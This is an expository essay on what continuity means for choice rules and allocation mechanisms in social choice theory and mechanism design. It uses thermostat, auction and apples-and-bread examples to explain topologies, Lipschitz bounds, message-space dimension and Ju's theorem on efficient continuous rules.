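# Continuity as a Condition on Choice Rules and Allocation Mechanisms

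## What does it mean for a choice rule to be continuous?

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Mechanism design studies the same problem when people may misreport what they want. Both fields use choice rules, which are functions that assign one outcome to every possible combination of reports. The outcome may be a candidate, a tax rate, the site of a fire station or a division of an inheritance. A choice rule is continuous if small changes in the reports produce only small changes in the outcome. Economists often assume continuity when they prove that no rule has a given set of good properties, or that only one family of rules does, so these results depend on how continuity is defined.

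### People, preferences and rules

Three housemates share a thermostat, and the outcome is its temperature setting. Each housemate has a preference, which is a ranking of all the outcomes, possibly with ties. Ana likes 18 degrees best, Ben 20 and Chloe 23, and each prefers settings closer to their ideal. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2026) also use a thermostat to introduce voting over temperatures. A utility function represents a ranking by giving better outcomes higher numbers, so many utility functions express the same ranking. Some choice rules use only the ranking (ordinal information), while others also use the size of the numbers (cardinal information). A profile lists one preference or one utility function for each person. Here each housemate's ideal temperature determines their whole ranking, so the profile can be written as (18, 20, 23). A choice rule whose outcome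 specifies who gets what is usually called an allocation rule.

An outcome is efficient if no other feasible outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Every setting from 18 to 23 is efficient, but 25 is not, because all three housemates would rather have 23. A rule is efficient if it selects an efficient outcome at every profile. It is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is anonymous if the outcome stays the same when people swap reports, so the setting would not change if Ana wanted 23 and Chloe wanted 18. It is unanimous if it selects the outcome everyone wants most whenever they agree on one, so the thermostat goes to 21 degrees when all three want 21.

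A rule can easily have some of these properties without the others. "Set it to whatever Ana wants" is efficient, strategy-proof and unanimous but not anonymous. It is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person always gets their best available outcome. "Always 20 degrees" is anonymous and, since no report has any effect, strategy-proof, but it is neither unanimous nor efficient. Both rules are continuous, which suggests that continuity alone excludes very little.

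### Convergence, and what counts as close

A rule f is continuous at a profile x if, for every sequence of profiles x(1), x(2), x(3), ... that converges to x, the outcomes f(x(1)), f(x(2)), f(x(3)), ... converge to f(x). The rule is continuous if this holds at every profile. For example, if Ana's reported ideal is 18.1, then 18.01, then 18.001 and so on, while the other reports stay fixed, the thermostat setting under a continuous rule must approach the setting for a report of exactly 18.

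Convergence of reports is defined only once we specify which reports are close to each other. This specification is called a topology. When people report points, such as ideal temperatures or locations on a map, ordinary distance supplies the topology, and *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) defines continuity this way. It is less obvious how to measure closeness between whole rankings of bundles of goods.

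Distance between preferences is easiest to define when preferences are linear, meaning that a person values each good at a constant rate. Ju (2003), in *Continuous selections from the Pareto correspondence and non-manipulability in exchange economies*, represents a linear preference by a vector of weights that sum to one, which is perpendicular to the person's indifference lines. The distance between two preferences is the distance between their vectors. For example, someone who weights apples and bread equally, at (0.5, 0.5), is about 0.14 away from someone with weights (0.6, 0.4). Ju also covers homothetic preferences, those in which doubling two bundles never changes how they compare. The distance between two of these is the largest gap, along any ray from the origin, between their indifference curves through the bundle with one unit of every good. A sequence of profiles converges when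 each person's preference does.

For general preferences the usual choice is closed convergence. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, state it as two conditions on a sequence of preferences and a proposed limit:

- Whenever the limit preference ranks x at least as high as y, there are pairs converging to (x, y) that the successive preferences rank the same way.
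- Whenever preferences along the sequence rank x(n) at least as high as y(n), and these pairs converge to some (x, y), the limit preference ranks x at least as high as y.

Suppose the nth person in a line values an apple at 1 + 1/n loaves. The limit should be someone who finds an apple and a loaf equally good. This person ranks a loaf at least as high as an apple, while nobody in the line does. But everyone in the line is indifferent between 1 + 1/n loaves and an apple, and those pairs converge to one loaf and one apple, so the first condition holds. In *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange*, Tierney (2021) explains that when preferences converge, the sets of bundles that people like at least as much as a given one get closer and closer. Tierney also defines a distance between two people's preferences over two goods. Each person likes any given bundle just as much as some bundle with equal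 amounts of both goods, and the distance is the largest gap between the two people's equal-amounts bundles. With ten apples and ten loaves in all, the (0.5, 0.5) person finds ten apples as good as five of each, the (0.6, 0.4) person finds them as good as six of each, and no other bundle gives a larger gap.

When reports are utilities, the simplest notion of closeness is the distance between the utility vectors, as in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016). Under this notion, two reports that express the same preference can be a positive distance apart. For three alternatives, the utilities (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0) rank all alternatives and lotteries the same way, but they are more than one unit apart.

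So continuity in utilities and continuity in preferences need not agree. In *Final Topology for Preference Spaces*, Schenone (2020) asks which topology on preferences would make them agree for every conceivable economic model. If total indifference is an admissible preference, only constant rules are continuous under that topology. Dividing a utility function by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and so on never changes the preference, but the utilities shrink to zero everywhere, and a utility function that is zero everywhere represents total indifference. Every preference is therefore arbitrarily close to total indifference. Closed convergence avoids this problem. Total indifference ranks one loaf at least as high as ten, but a person who likes bread ranks no nearby pair that way, so the first condition for closed convergence fails.

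Economists have argued over the choice of topology for this sort of reason. In *Social choice and the closed convergence topology*, Chichilnisky (1991) replied to several critics by revisiting an earlier theorem about aggregating preferences and replacing its topology, built for smooth preferences, with the closed convergence topology.

Lauwers (1999), in *Topological social choice*, points out that every rule is continuous under the discrete topology, in which no report counts as close to any other. With three candidates, for example, there are only six strict rankings and nothing between them. A sequence of ballots can converge only by reaching its limit after finitely many steps and staying there, so the outcome also stays at its value at the limit. A rule is therefore continuous in this sense even if changing a single ballot can change the winner. The thermostat in the Edinburgh slides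 has settings from −10 to 40 in steps of five degrees, which allows only finitely many rankings, so continuity excludes no rules there either. It can exclude some once the dial turns smoothly and people can report any number.

Continuity places no restriction on a choice rule when the reports are discrete. It is most restrictive when reports vary smoothly and only the outcomes are discrete.

### The median, the average and the higher bidder

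The median rule sets the thermostat to the middle report, which is 20 degrees at (18, 20, 23). If Ben's ideal rises from 20 to 24, the setting rises with it to 23 and then stays there, because Chloe's report has become the middle one. The setting's path has a kink at 23 but no jump.

Suppose each report moves by at most one degree, and call the old median m. At least two of the three reports were no higher than m, so after the change those two are no higher than m + 1, and the new median cannot exceed m + 1. By the same reasoning, it is at least m − 1. This works for any smaller change too, so the median is continuous. The kink does matter if we require smoothness. Ju notes that several of the best-known strategy-proof rules, including median-type rules, are not differentiable, so this requirement would exclude them.

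The median is also strategy-proof here. Chloe, who wants 23, gets 20. If she reports 31, the median is still 20, and if she reports 19, she lowers the setting to 19. Her option set is the set of outcomes she can bring about by varying her report while the others' reports stay fixed. With Ana at 18 and Ben at 20, it is the interval from 18 to 20, and the rule gives her the point in it closest to her report. Jia proves that every strategy-proof rule for reported points gives each person a point in their option set that is nearest to their report.

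The average of (18, 20, 23) is about 20.3. If one housemate's report moves by three degrees, the average moves by one, so the rule is continuous. It is also efficient, anonymous and unanimous, but it gives people an incentive to misreport. Chloe can report 31, which makes the average (18 + 20 + 31)/3 = 23, exactly what she wants. *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* (2017) notes that the mean is a continuous solution when the set of outcomes is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Otherwise, the mean can fall outside the set. For example, the average of three different spots on the shore of a round lake is in the water.

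Suppose two people, A and B, bid for a painting, and the higher bidder gets it. If A bids 100 and B bids 99, 99.9, 99.99 and so on, A wins every time. If B instead bids 101, 100.1, 100.01 and so on, B wins every time. Both sequences of bid profiles converge to (100, 100), so continuity would require A and B to each get the painting at the tie. No tie-breaking convention solves this. If A wins ties, the outcome still jumps at the limit of the second sequence, and a coin toss is far from both limits.

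### Four ideas under one name

Continuity without a qualifier means that the whole outcome varies continuously with all the reports together, as defined above. Several related ideas are also called continuity, and a theorem that uses one of them may be false for another.

One kind of continuity requires a person's own share to vary continuously with that person's own report. Tierney (2021) observes that strategy-proofness almost implies this kind of continuity, because each person gets a favourite from an option set that the others determine. A small change in the person's preference changes the favourite only slightly, unless the option set has a gap. For example, if Ben could bring about only 18 or 23 degrees, the temperature would jump from 18 to 23 as his ideal rose past 20.5. If every temperature from 18 to 23 were available, there would be no jump.

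Even if a person's own share varies continuously with their report, other people's shares may jump. For example, an executor might always receive 1,000 euros from an estate and report a number from 0 to 100, with the remainder going to one heir if the number exceeds 50 and to the other heir if not. The executor's share is constant, but the heirs' shares jump. Such rules violate non-bossiness, the condition that nobody can change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves. Tierney concludes that when option sets have no gaps, full continuity adds only the requirement that each person's influence on others be continuous, provided the rule is strategy-proof.

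Another notion of continuity requires only that people's welfare change continuously, even if the physical outcome jumps. In the painting example, the winner could pay the loser's bid, with both bidding what the painting is worth to them. When A bids 100 and B bids 99.9, A gains 0.1. As B's bid rises to 100, A's gain shrinks to zero, and it stays at zero once B bids more, because A then gets nothing and pays nothing. The painting changes hands abruptly at the tie, but neither bidder's welfare jumps. If the winner paid nothing, A's welfare would drop from 100 to zero at the tie.

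Basu and Mukherjee (2021), in *Continuous and strategyproof mechanisms*, define continuity for a single indivisible object by requiring that anyone who wins all along a converging sequence of profiles but loses at the limit, or the reverse, be indifferent at the limit between winning and losing. Tierney (2022), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Matching with Transfers*, handles packages of objects by converting what each person receives into the amount of money that, held together with some fixed item, would leave the person equally well off. Welfare continuity means that this amount varies continuously with the profile. An auction can satisfy welfare continuity while violating outcome continuity at every tie.

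The remaining idea, uniform continuity, is stronger than plain continuity and limits how fast an outcome may change. Under plain continuity, how close two reports must be to guarantee nearly equal outcomes can depend on where they lie in the domain, whereas uniform continuity requires one standard of closeness to work everywhere. Ehlers and colleagues give an example of a rule that is continuous but not uniformly continuous. One person reports utilities for alternatives a, b and c, in that order of preference, and the rule computes θ, the position of b's utility on a scale from 0 at c's utility to 1 at a's. It then selects a with probability 1/2 − θ²/4, b with probability θ/2, and c with the remaining probability. The report (1, 0.2, 0) yields probabilities of 0.49, 0.10 and 0.41, and the report (1, 0.8, 0) yields 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26.

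If all the utilities are divided by 100, the values of θ don't change, so neither do the two lotteries, but the reports are only 0.006 apart. Near zero, arbitrarily small differences in the report can produce this same large difference in the lottery. The rule is still continuous, because a report of exactly zero for everything is not in the domain. Ehlers and colleagues also apply both conditions only among utility vectors with the same ranking of alternatives, so the outcome may jump when the ranking changes.

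A Lipschitz bound is stricter still, requiring that the outcome move by at most a constant times the change in the reports. For the median, the constant is one when the change is measured by the largest move in any single report. Jia proves similar bounds for every continuous strategy-proof rule on points in ordinary space. The outcome never moves farther than the sum of the distances the reports move, and never farther than √d times the largest single move, where d is the number of dimensions. The second bound equals the median's on a line and, unlike the sum, does not grow with the number of people.

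For rules outside that class, one can design the rule to meet a chosen bound. *Lipschitz Continuous Allocations for Optimization Games* (2024) does this for sharing the proceeds or costs of a joint project, and gives algorithms with stated Lipschitz constants.

Voting theorists use the word to mean something else. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) adopts H. Peyton Young's definition, under which a voting rule is continuous if a fixed group of voters, once outnumbered heavily enough by another group, can only break ties among the candidates the larger group would choose. This condition applies even when ballots are discrete.

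### One limit, and connected domains

The argument about the painting relied on the fact that a sequence has at most one limit. If two sequences of profiles converge to the same profile, and a continuous rule's outcomes converge to a along one and to b along the other, then a and b are the same outcome. Impossibility proofs use this by choosing two sequences that converge to the same profile and working out, from efficiency or some other property, what must happen along each.

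*Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) gives a short example. An allocation rule is scale-invariant if multiplying all the reports by the same positive number leaves the outcome unchanged. Dividing a prize in proportion to reported claims is such a rule: claims of (2, 1) give two thirds and one third, and claims of (1, 5) give one sixth and five sixths. These shares stay the same as both profiles shrink towards (0, 0), so continuity at (0, 0) would require two different divisions there. The same argument applies to any two profiles, so a scale-invariant rule that is continuous at zero gives the same division everywhere. The usual solution is to exclude the zero profile from the domain.

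A set of profiles is connected if it cannot be split into two separated parts, and a continuous function from a connected set to a finite set is constant. Suppose the housemates' old boiler can only be on or off, and a rule chooses between the two based on three reported temperatures. Suppose also that the boiler is off at (18, 18, 18) and on at (22, 22, 22). If all three reports rise together smoothly from 18 to 22, there is a point up to which the boiler stays off. If the rule selects "off" at that point, the boiler is on at profiles arbitrarily close above it. If the rule selects "on", the boiler is off at profiles just below it. Either way, some sequence of profiles converges to the point while its outcomes do not converge to the outcome there, so the rule is not continuous. A continuous rule must therefore keep the boiler on at every profile or off at every profile.

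The general proof uses the same idea. Finitely many outcomes lie some minimum distance apart, so a continuous rule must choose the same outcome at all profiles close enough to a given one. The profiles that lead to each outcome therefore form an open set, and these sets do not overlap. A connected domain cannot be divided into two or more such sets, so the rule chooses the same outcome at every profile.

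Linear preferences over apples and bread form a connected domain, since one can move continuously from any pair of weights to any other. Ballots over three candidates form a disconnected domain under the discrete topology, so a continuous rule on them can elect different candidates for different ballots.

A continuous rule must be constant if its domain is connected and it has finitely many outcomes, but either condition alone is not enough. Suppose B's bid for the painting is fixed at 100 and A may bid 90 or less or 110 or more, but nothing in between. This domain is disconnected, and "the higher bidder gets it" is continuous because no sequence of permitted bids converges to the tie. Similarly, if the housemates can choose any setting on the dial, there are infinitely many outcomes, and the median moves continuously from 18 to 22 as their reports do.

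## Why is continuity required of a rule?

Continuity can be so restrictive that only constant rules satisfy it, as on a connected domain with finitely many outcomes. Economists give several reasons for imposing it. Some support continuity of the whole outcome, while others support only continuity of welfare or a limit on how fast the outcome may change. The most technical reason concerns the messages people send more than the rule that turns them into an outcome.

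### Errors in the reports

Ju points out that a rule needs information about preferences, which may be inaccurate even if everyone is willing to tell the truth. Chloe may not know whether she likes 23 degrees best or 22.9. Under a discontinuous rule, such a small difference can cause a large change in the choice.

Anyone's report may contain an error, so this reason supports continuity of the whole outcome in all the reports together. It also supports a stronger condition, because continuity guarantees only that the effect of an error vanishes as the error shrinks to zero, and actual errors have a definite size. Suppose the thermostat setting is 18 degrees if the average report is at most 20, is 23 if the average is at least 20.01, and rises in a straight line in between. This rule is continuous, but if one of the three reports is off by 0.03 degrees, the average moves by 0.01 and the setting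 can move by five degrees. Under the median rule, the same error moves the setting by at most 0.03 degrees.

Someone who worries about errors should therefore want a Lipschitz bound with a small constant. The constant is 1 for the median and 500 for the steep rule. Uniform continuity would not exclude the steep rule, because every continuous rule is uniformly continuous when reports come from a closed and bounded range, such as 10 to 30 degrees. The steep rule is also not much safer than one that jumps from 18 to 23 when the average passes 20. Under either rule, an error of a few hundredths of a degree can change the outcome by several degrees, but only if the average is close to 20.

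If people care only about how well off they are, welfare continuity is enough. If the winner of the painting pays the loser's bid and a clerk records A's bid of 100 as 99.8, B wins with a bid of 99.9. A loses only the 0.1 they would have gained.

### Unfair effects and small lies

Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, adds a fairness reason and a strategic reason, and Basu and Mukherjee cite both to support their own continuity condition. Thomson has in mind some rules that Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein devised in 1981, in which one person's preferences determine which of two others receives everything. The executor whose number decides which heir gets the remainder of the estate is in the same position as that person.

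Thomson argues that the exact preferences of the participants, like the exact amounts of the goods, are accidental features of their situation. Participants could well object if a small error, or the correction of one, had a large effect on what they receive. The objection would be much weaker if the executor's number were the percentage of the remainder that goes to the first heir, because changing it from 50 to 50.01 would then move only 50 euros out of 500,000.

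The complaint is mostly about people's welfare, so welfare continuity, the kind Basu and Mukherjee require, would address much of it. Thomson doesn't want to impose continuity everywhere. It can rule out changes that would make everyone better off, and Thomson finds it unnatural in some settings, such as John Nash's 1950 model of bargaining, where people choose among feasible combinations of utilities.

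The strategic reason is that people can profit from lies nobody would notice if small misreports can have large effects. Some of the data in an allocation problem must come from the participants, and nobody knows the data exactly. Under the average rule, by contrast, Chloe moves the setting by only a thirtieth of a degree if she exaggerates by 0.1. Continuity alone is again too weak, because under the steep rule she can gain five degrees by exaggerating by 0.03. A Lipschitz bound limits how much a lie of a given size can change the outcome.

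This reason has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that other people can detect large lies. They may be able to if the report concerns a cost or a quantity of goods, but Thomson concedes elsewhere in the same paper that nobody can establish for sure that someone has misrepresented a preference. Second, if the rule is strategy-proof, no lie of any size benefits the liar. The remaining worry is then collusion. The executor has nothing to gain from lying, but the disappointed heir could pay the executor to write 50.01 instead of 50. This is worthwhile because the heirs' shares jump, so the argument supports continuity of the whole outcome, not just of each person's share with respect to their own report.

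### Slips in the messages

People often bid, vote or name quantities instead of reporting their preferences. A game form specifies the messages each person may send and an outcome function, which assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. The messages are in Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own.

Postlewaite and Wettstein (1989), in *Feasible and Continuous Implementation*, construct a game form for economies in which people trade what they own. Its Nash equilibria lead to exactly the constrained Walrasian outcomes, which are those of a competitive market where prices balance supply and demand, except that nobody may ask for more than the whole economy contains. The outcome function is continuous and yields a feasible allocation even when people are not in equilibrium. Ju explains that continuity matters here because it makes an equilibrium robust to small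 mistakes in people's strategies. If a trader types 5.01 instead of 5, the resulting allocation is close to the intended one.

An outcome function can be continuous in messages while the choice rule it produces is discontinuous in preferences. Suppose Ben alone controls a thermostat and can turn its dial to any temperature. The outcome function is continuous because the setting equals his message. But if Ben likes both 18 and 23 degrees and dislikes everything in between, a slight change in his preferences can make him turn the dial from 18 to 23, so the rule that selects his favourite temperature is discontinuous.

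As Ju notes, the outcome function and the rule coincide when people report their preferences directly. Protection against slips is a reason for a continuous rule in that case, but otherwise only for a continuous outcome function. As with errors in reports, a Lipschitz bound would protect better than continuity does.

### How much people must communicate

Friedrich Hayek argued that prices summarise knowledge too extensive for anyone to pass on to a central planner. In the 1970s, Leonid Hurwicz, and Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, made this idea precise by measuring communication by the dimension of the message space, roughly the number of real numbers needed to specify a message. Segal (2006) summarises their results for economies with convex preferences, in which people like mixtures of bundles at least as much as extremes. In these economies, competitive equilibrium verifies that an allocation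 is efficient using the fewest real numbers of any continuous mechanism.

In verification, an announcer proposes prices and a trade for each person. People look only at their own preferences and possessions, and accept if the proposed trade is the best they can afford at these prices. Suppose Ana has ten apples, Ben has ten loaves, and each person's utility is the number of apples they hold times the number of loaves. The announcer proposes a price of one loaf per apple and a trade of five apples for five loaves. Ana can afford any bundle of ten items, and five of each gives her the highest utility, so she accepts. Ben accepts for the same reason. Verifying this trade takes only two numbers, a price and a quantity.

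With K people and L goods, there are L − 1 relative prices. Each person's trade must balance at these prices, so L − 1 quantities describe it. The last person's trade follows from everyone else's, so only K − 1 trades need to be included. The message therefore contains (L − 1) + (K − 1)(L − 1) = K(L − 1) numbers. For three people and ten goods, that is 27 numbers.

Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, compares this with a rule that chooses the allocation maximising the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities while leaving nobody worse off than before the trade. The utilities are Cobb-Douglas, like Ana's and Ben's, meaning that they multiply the quantities of the goods after raising each to a power that reflects the good's importance. Jordan proves that messages for this rule need at least KL dimensions, or 30 in the example. A full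 description of everyone's possessions and utility functions would take 60 numbers.

### Packing two numbers into one

These counts are meaningful only if there is some restriction on how people encode information. If Ana has to communicate 0.1234 and 0.9876, she can alternate their digits and send the single number 0.19283746. The recipient takes every other digit to recover each number. The same method extends to 27 numbers, and to numbers with infinitely many digits (if everyone writes 0.5 and never 0.4999...). Any finite list of numbers fits into a one-dimensional message, so the competitive process loses its advantage.

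Even a whole ranking can be packed into a single number. Tierney considers Leontief preferences, under which goods are useful only in certain combinations. No finite list of numbers can describe all these preferences continuously. But there are only as many of them as there are real numbers, so in principle one could assign each its own number and send that.

Digit packing can turn small errors into large ones. If Ana's first number is 0.5000 and her second is zero, the packed number is 0.5. If the first number falls to 0.4999, the packed number falls to 0.40909090. The recipient has a similar problem, because 0.41000000 decodes to (0.4000, 0.1000) but 0.40999999 decodes to (0.4999, 0.0999). An error in the eighth decimal place of the message changes the first number by almost a tenth.

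One way to stop a mechanism from packing many numbers into fewer is to require that the message vary continuously with what it describes. A continuous encoding of a higher-dimensional set into a lower-dimensional one must give some different members the same message. Jordan notes that encodings that avoid this are "necessarily not continuous on any open set", so requiring continuity near a single economy is enough to prove that the competitive process uses the fewest numbers.

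Requiring the decoding to be continuous instead would not be enough. In 1890 Giuseppe Peano constructed a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. Ana could send one number, a point's position along the curve, and the recipient could compute both coordinates from it by a continuous function. This works because the curve changes extremely fast. If the position is off by one part in 10,000, the point can be off by about one part in 100, and the ratio of the second error to the first grows as the errors get smaller.

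Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, require decoding to be Lipschitz continuous, so that small errors in a message cannot drastically distort its meaning. They treat two messages as close if people send them in similar circumstances. They show that any code meeting this condition needs at least as many numbers as the dimension of the message space, measured with this notion of closeness. The message-size argument therefore supports a bound on how fast decoding can change, since continuity alone is not enough for the result.

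### Why only the competitive process is so economical

Jordan also proves that, under certain conditions, the competitive process is the only one that needs just K(L − 1) numbers. The mechanism must always lead to an efficient allocation that leaves nobody worse off than with their initial possessions, and each person must be able to check a message using only their own characteristics. The regularity conditions are that the message space is connected, that each Cobb-Douglas economy has exactly one message, which varies continuously with people's characteristics, and that the messages for these economies form a closed subset of the message space.

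The proof first shows that a message determines both the trades and the price ratios at which people would be willing to trade a little more. Suppose the same message fitted one economy where, after the trades, an apple is worth one loaf to everyone, and another where it is worth two. In an economy made up of Ana from the first and Ben from the second, both would still accept the message, since they check it separately. But Ana would value an apple at one loaf and Ben at two, so they could both gain from another trade, and the allocation would not be efficient.

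Next, Jordan shows that the message conveys nothing beyond trades and price ratios. Even if people's possessions are fixed, varying their Cobb-Douglas preferences produces a K(L − 1)-dimensional family of economies, each needing a different message. Because messages vary continuously and their space also has only K(L − 1) dimensions, the messages used by this family include every message near any of them. No nearby messages are left to distinguish between economies with the same trades and price ratios.

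Finally, suppose someone subsidises others by giving up more than they receive at these prices. Jordan considers a much richer person with the same price ratios and the same proposed trade. By the previous step, this person gets the same message and must make the same trade. But someone that rich would be better off keeping their initial possessions, which contradicts the assumption that the mechanism makes nobody worse off. So nobody subsidises anyone else, and the trades are those of a competitive market.

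Jordan also shows what goes wrong without each regularity condition. The example without continuity has two people and two goods, and it divides the range of the price number into two halves. Numbers in the lower half encode the prices of an ordinary market. Numbers in the upper half encode prices in a market where the second person gives the first some income before trading, so the price number also encodes whether there is a transfer. The second person's characteristics determine which half applies, and the message jumps between the halves when those characteristics cross a boundary. The mechanism still uses two numbers and meets all of Jordan's other conditions, but it often reaches allocations that are not competitive.

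Jordan points out that his condition cannot be extended much further, because the competitive process itself would fail a broader version. Outside the Cobb-Douglas class, an economy can have several competitive equilibria, so there is no longer exactly one message for each economy.

Nisan and Segal object that a continuity restriction also excludes the communication of discrete allocations. "The painting goes to A" is a very simple message, but it can vary continuously with the bids only if it never changes. They therefore allow discrete messages. Their main result, which does not need the restriction, is that people must in effect discover prices that support the allocation with the highest total value in order to find it. With 30 different objects for sale, this can mean a price for each of the more than one billion possible packages.

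### From messages to rules

Jordan's condition applies to messages, whereas Tierney applies the argument to rules. Tierney starts from the premise that people cannot describe a general preference in finite time, so a usable rule must depend on only finitely many numbers per person. Mount and Reiter's *A Lower Bound on Computational Complexity Given by Revelation Mechanisms* (1996) provides the basis for this by using the dimension of a message space to measure how many variables a smooth function depends on. This measure also gives a lower bound on the amount of computation needed to evaluate the function.

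A rule sorts all possible economies into groups within which the outcome is the same, and one message is enough for each group. Tierney argues that without some regularity condition these groups could be arbitrarily intricate. The messages might then consist of finitely many numbers but depend on preferences in an infinitely convoluted way, which "trades one form of complexity for another". Tierney therefore requires the rule to be continuous, and characterises the rules that satisfy this and several other conditions.

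The argument is less decisive for rules than for messages. Tierney's definition of a mechanism already requires each person's message to vary continuously with their preference, which excludes digit packing in the messages. Continuity of the rule mainly constrains the function from messages to outcomes. It also excludes some rules that need very little information. For example, the executor's rule is discontinuous, even though it depends only on whether a number exceeds 50 and so needs just one yes-or-no answer. Conversely, a continuous rule may need numbers with infinitely many digits. Tierney acknowledges that even a finite list of perfectly precise numbers is far more than anyone can communicate.

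### Influence on other people

Tierney's second argument is that continuity requires little more than one would want anyway. A strategy-proof rule already makes each person's own share continuous in their own report, except where option sets have gaps. In Tierney's model, people can consume any quantities of two goods, and any mixture of two possible bundles is also possible, so Tierney finds it reasonable for option sets to be convex too, which rules out gaps. Continuity then restricts only the effect that people have on each other.

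This shows where the condition applies, but not why a rule's effects on others should be continuous. For that, we have to return to Thomson's point about fairness. Under the executor's rule, for example, only the heirs have reason to complain.

Assuming convex option sets is also less natural for some outcomes than for others. If a town can build its fire station on only two sites, a resident who can influence the choice has an option set with a gap. Continuity has a drawback even for divisible goods. Tierney's rules may use different prices for different profiles, but a continuous rule can switch between two prices only if all trade first shrinks to zero.

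### Simpler proofs

Some authors impose continuity because it helps them prove results. Lin Zhou showed in 1991 that, with two people, every efficient and strategy-proof rule for exchanging goods is dictatorial. This result is notoriously difficult to extend to more people, but Ju does so for linear preferences, and for homothetic preferences over two goods, by adding continuity. In *Non-bossy single object auctions*, Mishra and Quadir (2014) use what they call a mild continuity condition to get a simpler description of the rules that are non-bossy and compatible with truthful bidding. Authors also sometimes assume continuity for tractability in models of delegation, where someone lets a better-informed person choose within limits.

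A proof that assumes continuity only for technical convenience may use any kind of continuity, but that convenience gives no reason to prefer continuous rules. If an impossibility theorem assumes continuity only to make the proof work, it leaves open whether a discontinuous rule could have all the other properties. Thomson recommends that authors who use non-bossiness for its technical help say so instead of offering doubtful arguments for it, and the same advice seems sensible for continuity.

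### Continuity in beliefs

Oury and Tercieux (2012), in *Continuous Implementation*, study a different kind of robustness: whether a mechanism still works when the planner has a slightly wrong model of what people know about the state of the world and believe about each other. A rule is continuously implementable if some mechanism has, in every larger model that contains the planner's, an equilibrium whose outcomes converge to the intended ones as people's actual beliefs converge to those in the planner's model.

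Continuity in beliefs can be very restrictive even where continuity in reports excludes nothing. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2022), in *Continuous implementation with direct revelation mechanisms*, assume that the planner's model contains only finitely many types of people, so no sequence of different reports can converge. The restriction depends instead on when two people's beliefs count as close. A first-order belief is about the state of the world, a second-order belief is also about other people's first-order beliefs, and so on without end.

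Oury and Tercieux use the product topology, which gives first-order beliefs a weight of 1/2, second-order beliefs 1/4, third-order beliefs 1/8, and so on. Two people whose beliefs agree up to the tenth order are therefore at most about 0.001 apart, however much they disagree at higher orders. Chen and colleagues also consider the uniform-weak topology, in which the distance is the largest gap at any order, so the same two people can be far apart.

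Chen and colleagues compare the uniform-weak and product topologies for mechanisms in which people report their type. Under the uniform-weak topology, truthful reporting survives small mistakes in the planner's model roughly when each person strictly prefers to tell the truth if the others do. The product topology imposes a much stronger requirement, that truth-telling be the only rationalizable choice. A choice is rationalizable if a person could justify it by some reasonable belief about what others will do, where those others must be able to justify their choices in the same way. If a false report is rationalizable, Chen and colleagues can construct people with beliefs very close to the planner's model for whom it is the only sensible report. These people are almost certain that others will make the reports that justify theirs, those others hold similar beliefs about the next group, and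 so on.

de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2021), in *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design*, ask what happens if the chain is short. In level-k models, a level-1 person chooses the best response to truthful reports, a level-2 person chooses the best response to level-1 behaviour, and nobody goes beyond some fixed level. De Clippel and colleagues prove that any continuous rule that is implementable with such people is also continuously implementable. The exact limit on reasoning doesn't matter, as long as there is one.

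They trace the difference to the use of equilibrium. In equilibrium, the mechanism must give the right incentives to everyone in the larger models, including people the planner never considered. With bounded reasoning, it only has to give them to the people in the planner's own model. Continuity of the rule itself therefore largely protects a planner from small modelling mistakes if people reason only a few steps ahead, but much less if they play an equilibrium.

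## Why can a continuous and efficient rule not treat identical people equally?

Continuity protects people against small errors in their reports, but combined with efficiency it can force unequal treatment when a rule divides goods. In 2003 Ju proved that if people have linear preferences, every efficient and continuous rule gives everything to one fixed person whenever all preferences are the same. Such a rule is called diagonally dictatorial because the profiles at which everyone has the same preference form the diagonal of the set of all profiles. The theorem does not need to assume that people cannot gain by lying.

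### Two people and two goods

Ana and Ben divide one kilo of apples and one kilo of bread. Each has the utility p·x1 + x2, where x1 is the person's kilos of apples, x2 is their kilos of bread, and p is how many kilos of bread a kilo of apples is worth to them. If Ana gets (x1, x2), Ben gets the rest.

When p is 1 for both, every division is efficient, since any transfer that helps one of them hurts the other by the same amount. Now suppose p is 1.1 for Ana and 1 for Ben. If Ana has some bread and Ben has some apples, both can gain by trading. For example, if Ana gives 105 grams of bread for 100 grams of apples, each gains the equivalent of five grams of bread. An efficient division must therefore leave Ana without bread or Ben without apples, so Ana's bundle is (x, 0) or (1, y). These bundles form the bottom and right edges of a square with apples on the horizontal axis and bread on the vertical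 axis, and they are the same whether Ana's p is 1.1 or 1.0001.

If Ana's p is lower than Ben's, she should give up apples for bread. Her bundle is then on the left edge, at (0, y), or on the top edge, at (x, 1).

Under any efficient and continuous rule, if Ben's p stays at 1 and Ana's p falls towards 1 through 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on, her bundle is always on the bottom or right edge. By continuity, these bundles approach the one she gets when both have p = 1, and because the edges include their endpoints, that bundle is also on the bottom or right edge. If Ana's p instead rises towards 1 through 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the same reasoning puts that bundle on the left or top edge. The only points that lie on both pairs of edges are the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), so Ana gets either nothing or everything when both have p = 1.

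In the painting example, each sequence of bids determined a single winner, and the winners differed. Here each sequence allows a range of possible bundles, but the ranges share only two corners.

If an efficient rule gives Ana and Ben equal halves when both have p = 1, an arbitrarily small change in Ana's p transfers at least half a kilo of apples or bread from one to the other, because the bundle (0.5, 0.5) is half a kilo from every edge.

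### The same person every time

The proof works for any value of p that Ana and Ben share, but it doesn't yet exclude a rule that gives everything to Ana when both have p = 1 and everything to Ben when both have p = 2. Connectedness excludes such a rule. As both values rise together from 1 to 2, Ana's bundle changes continuously and is always (0, 0) or (1, 1), so it can never switch. The same person therefore gets everything whenever Ana and Ben have the same p.

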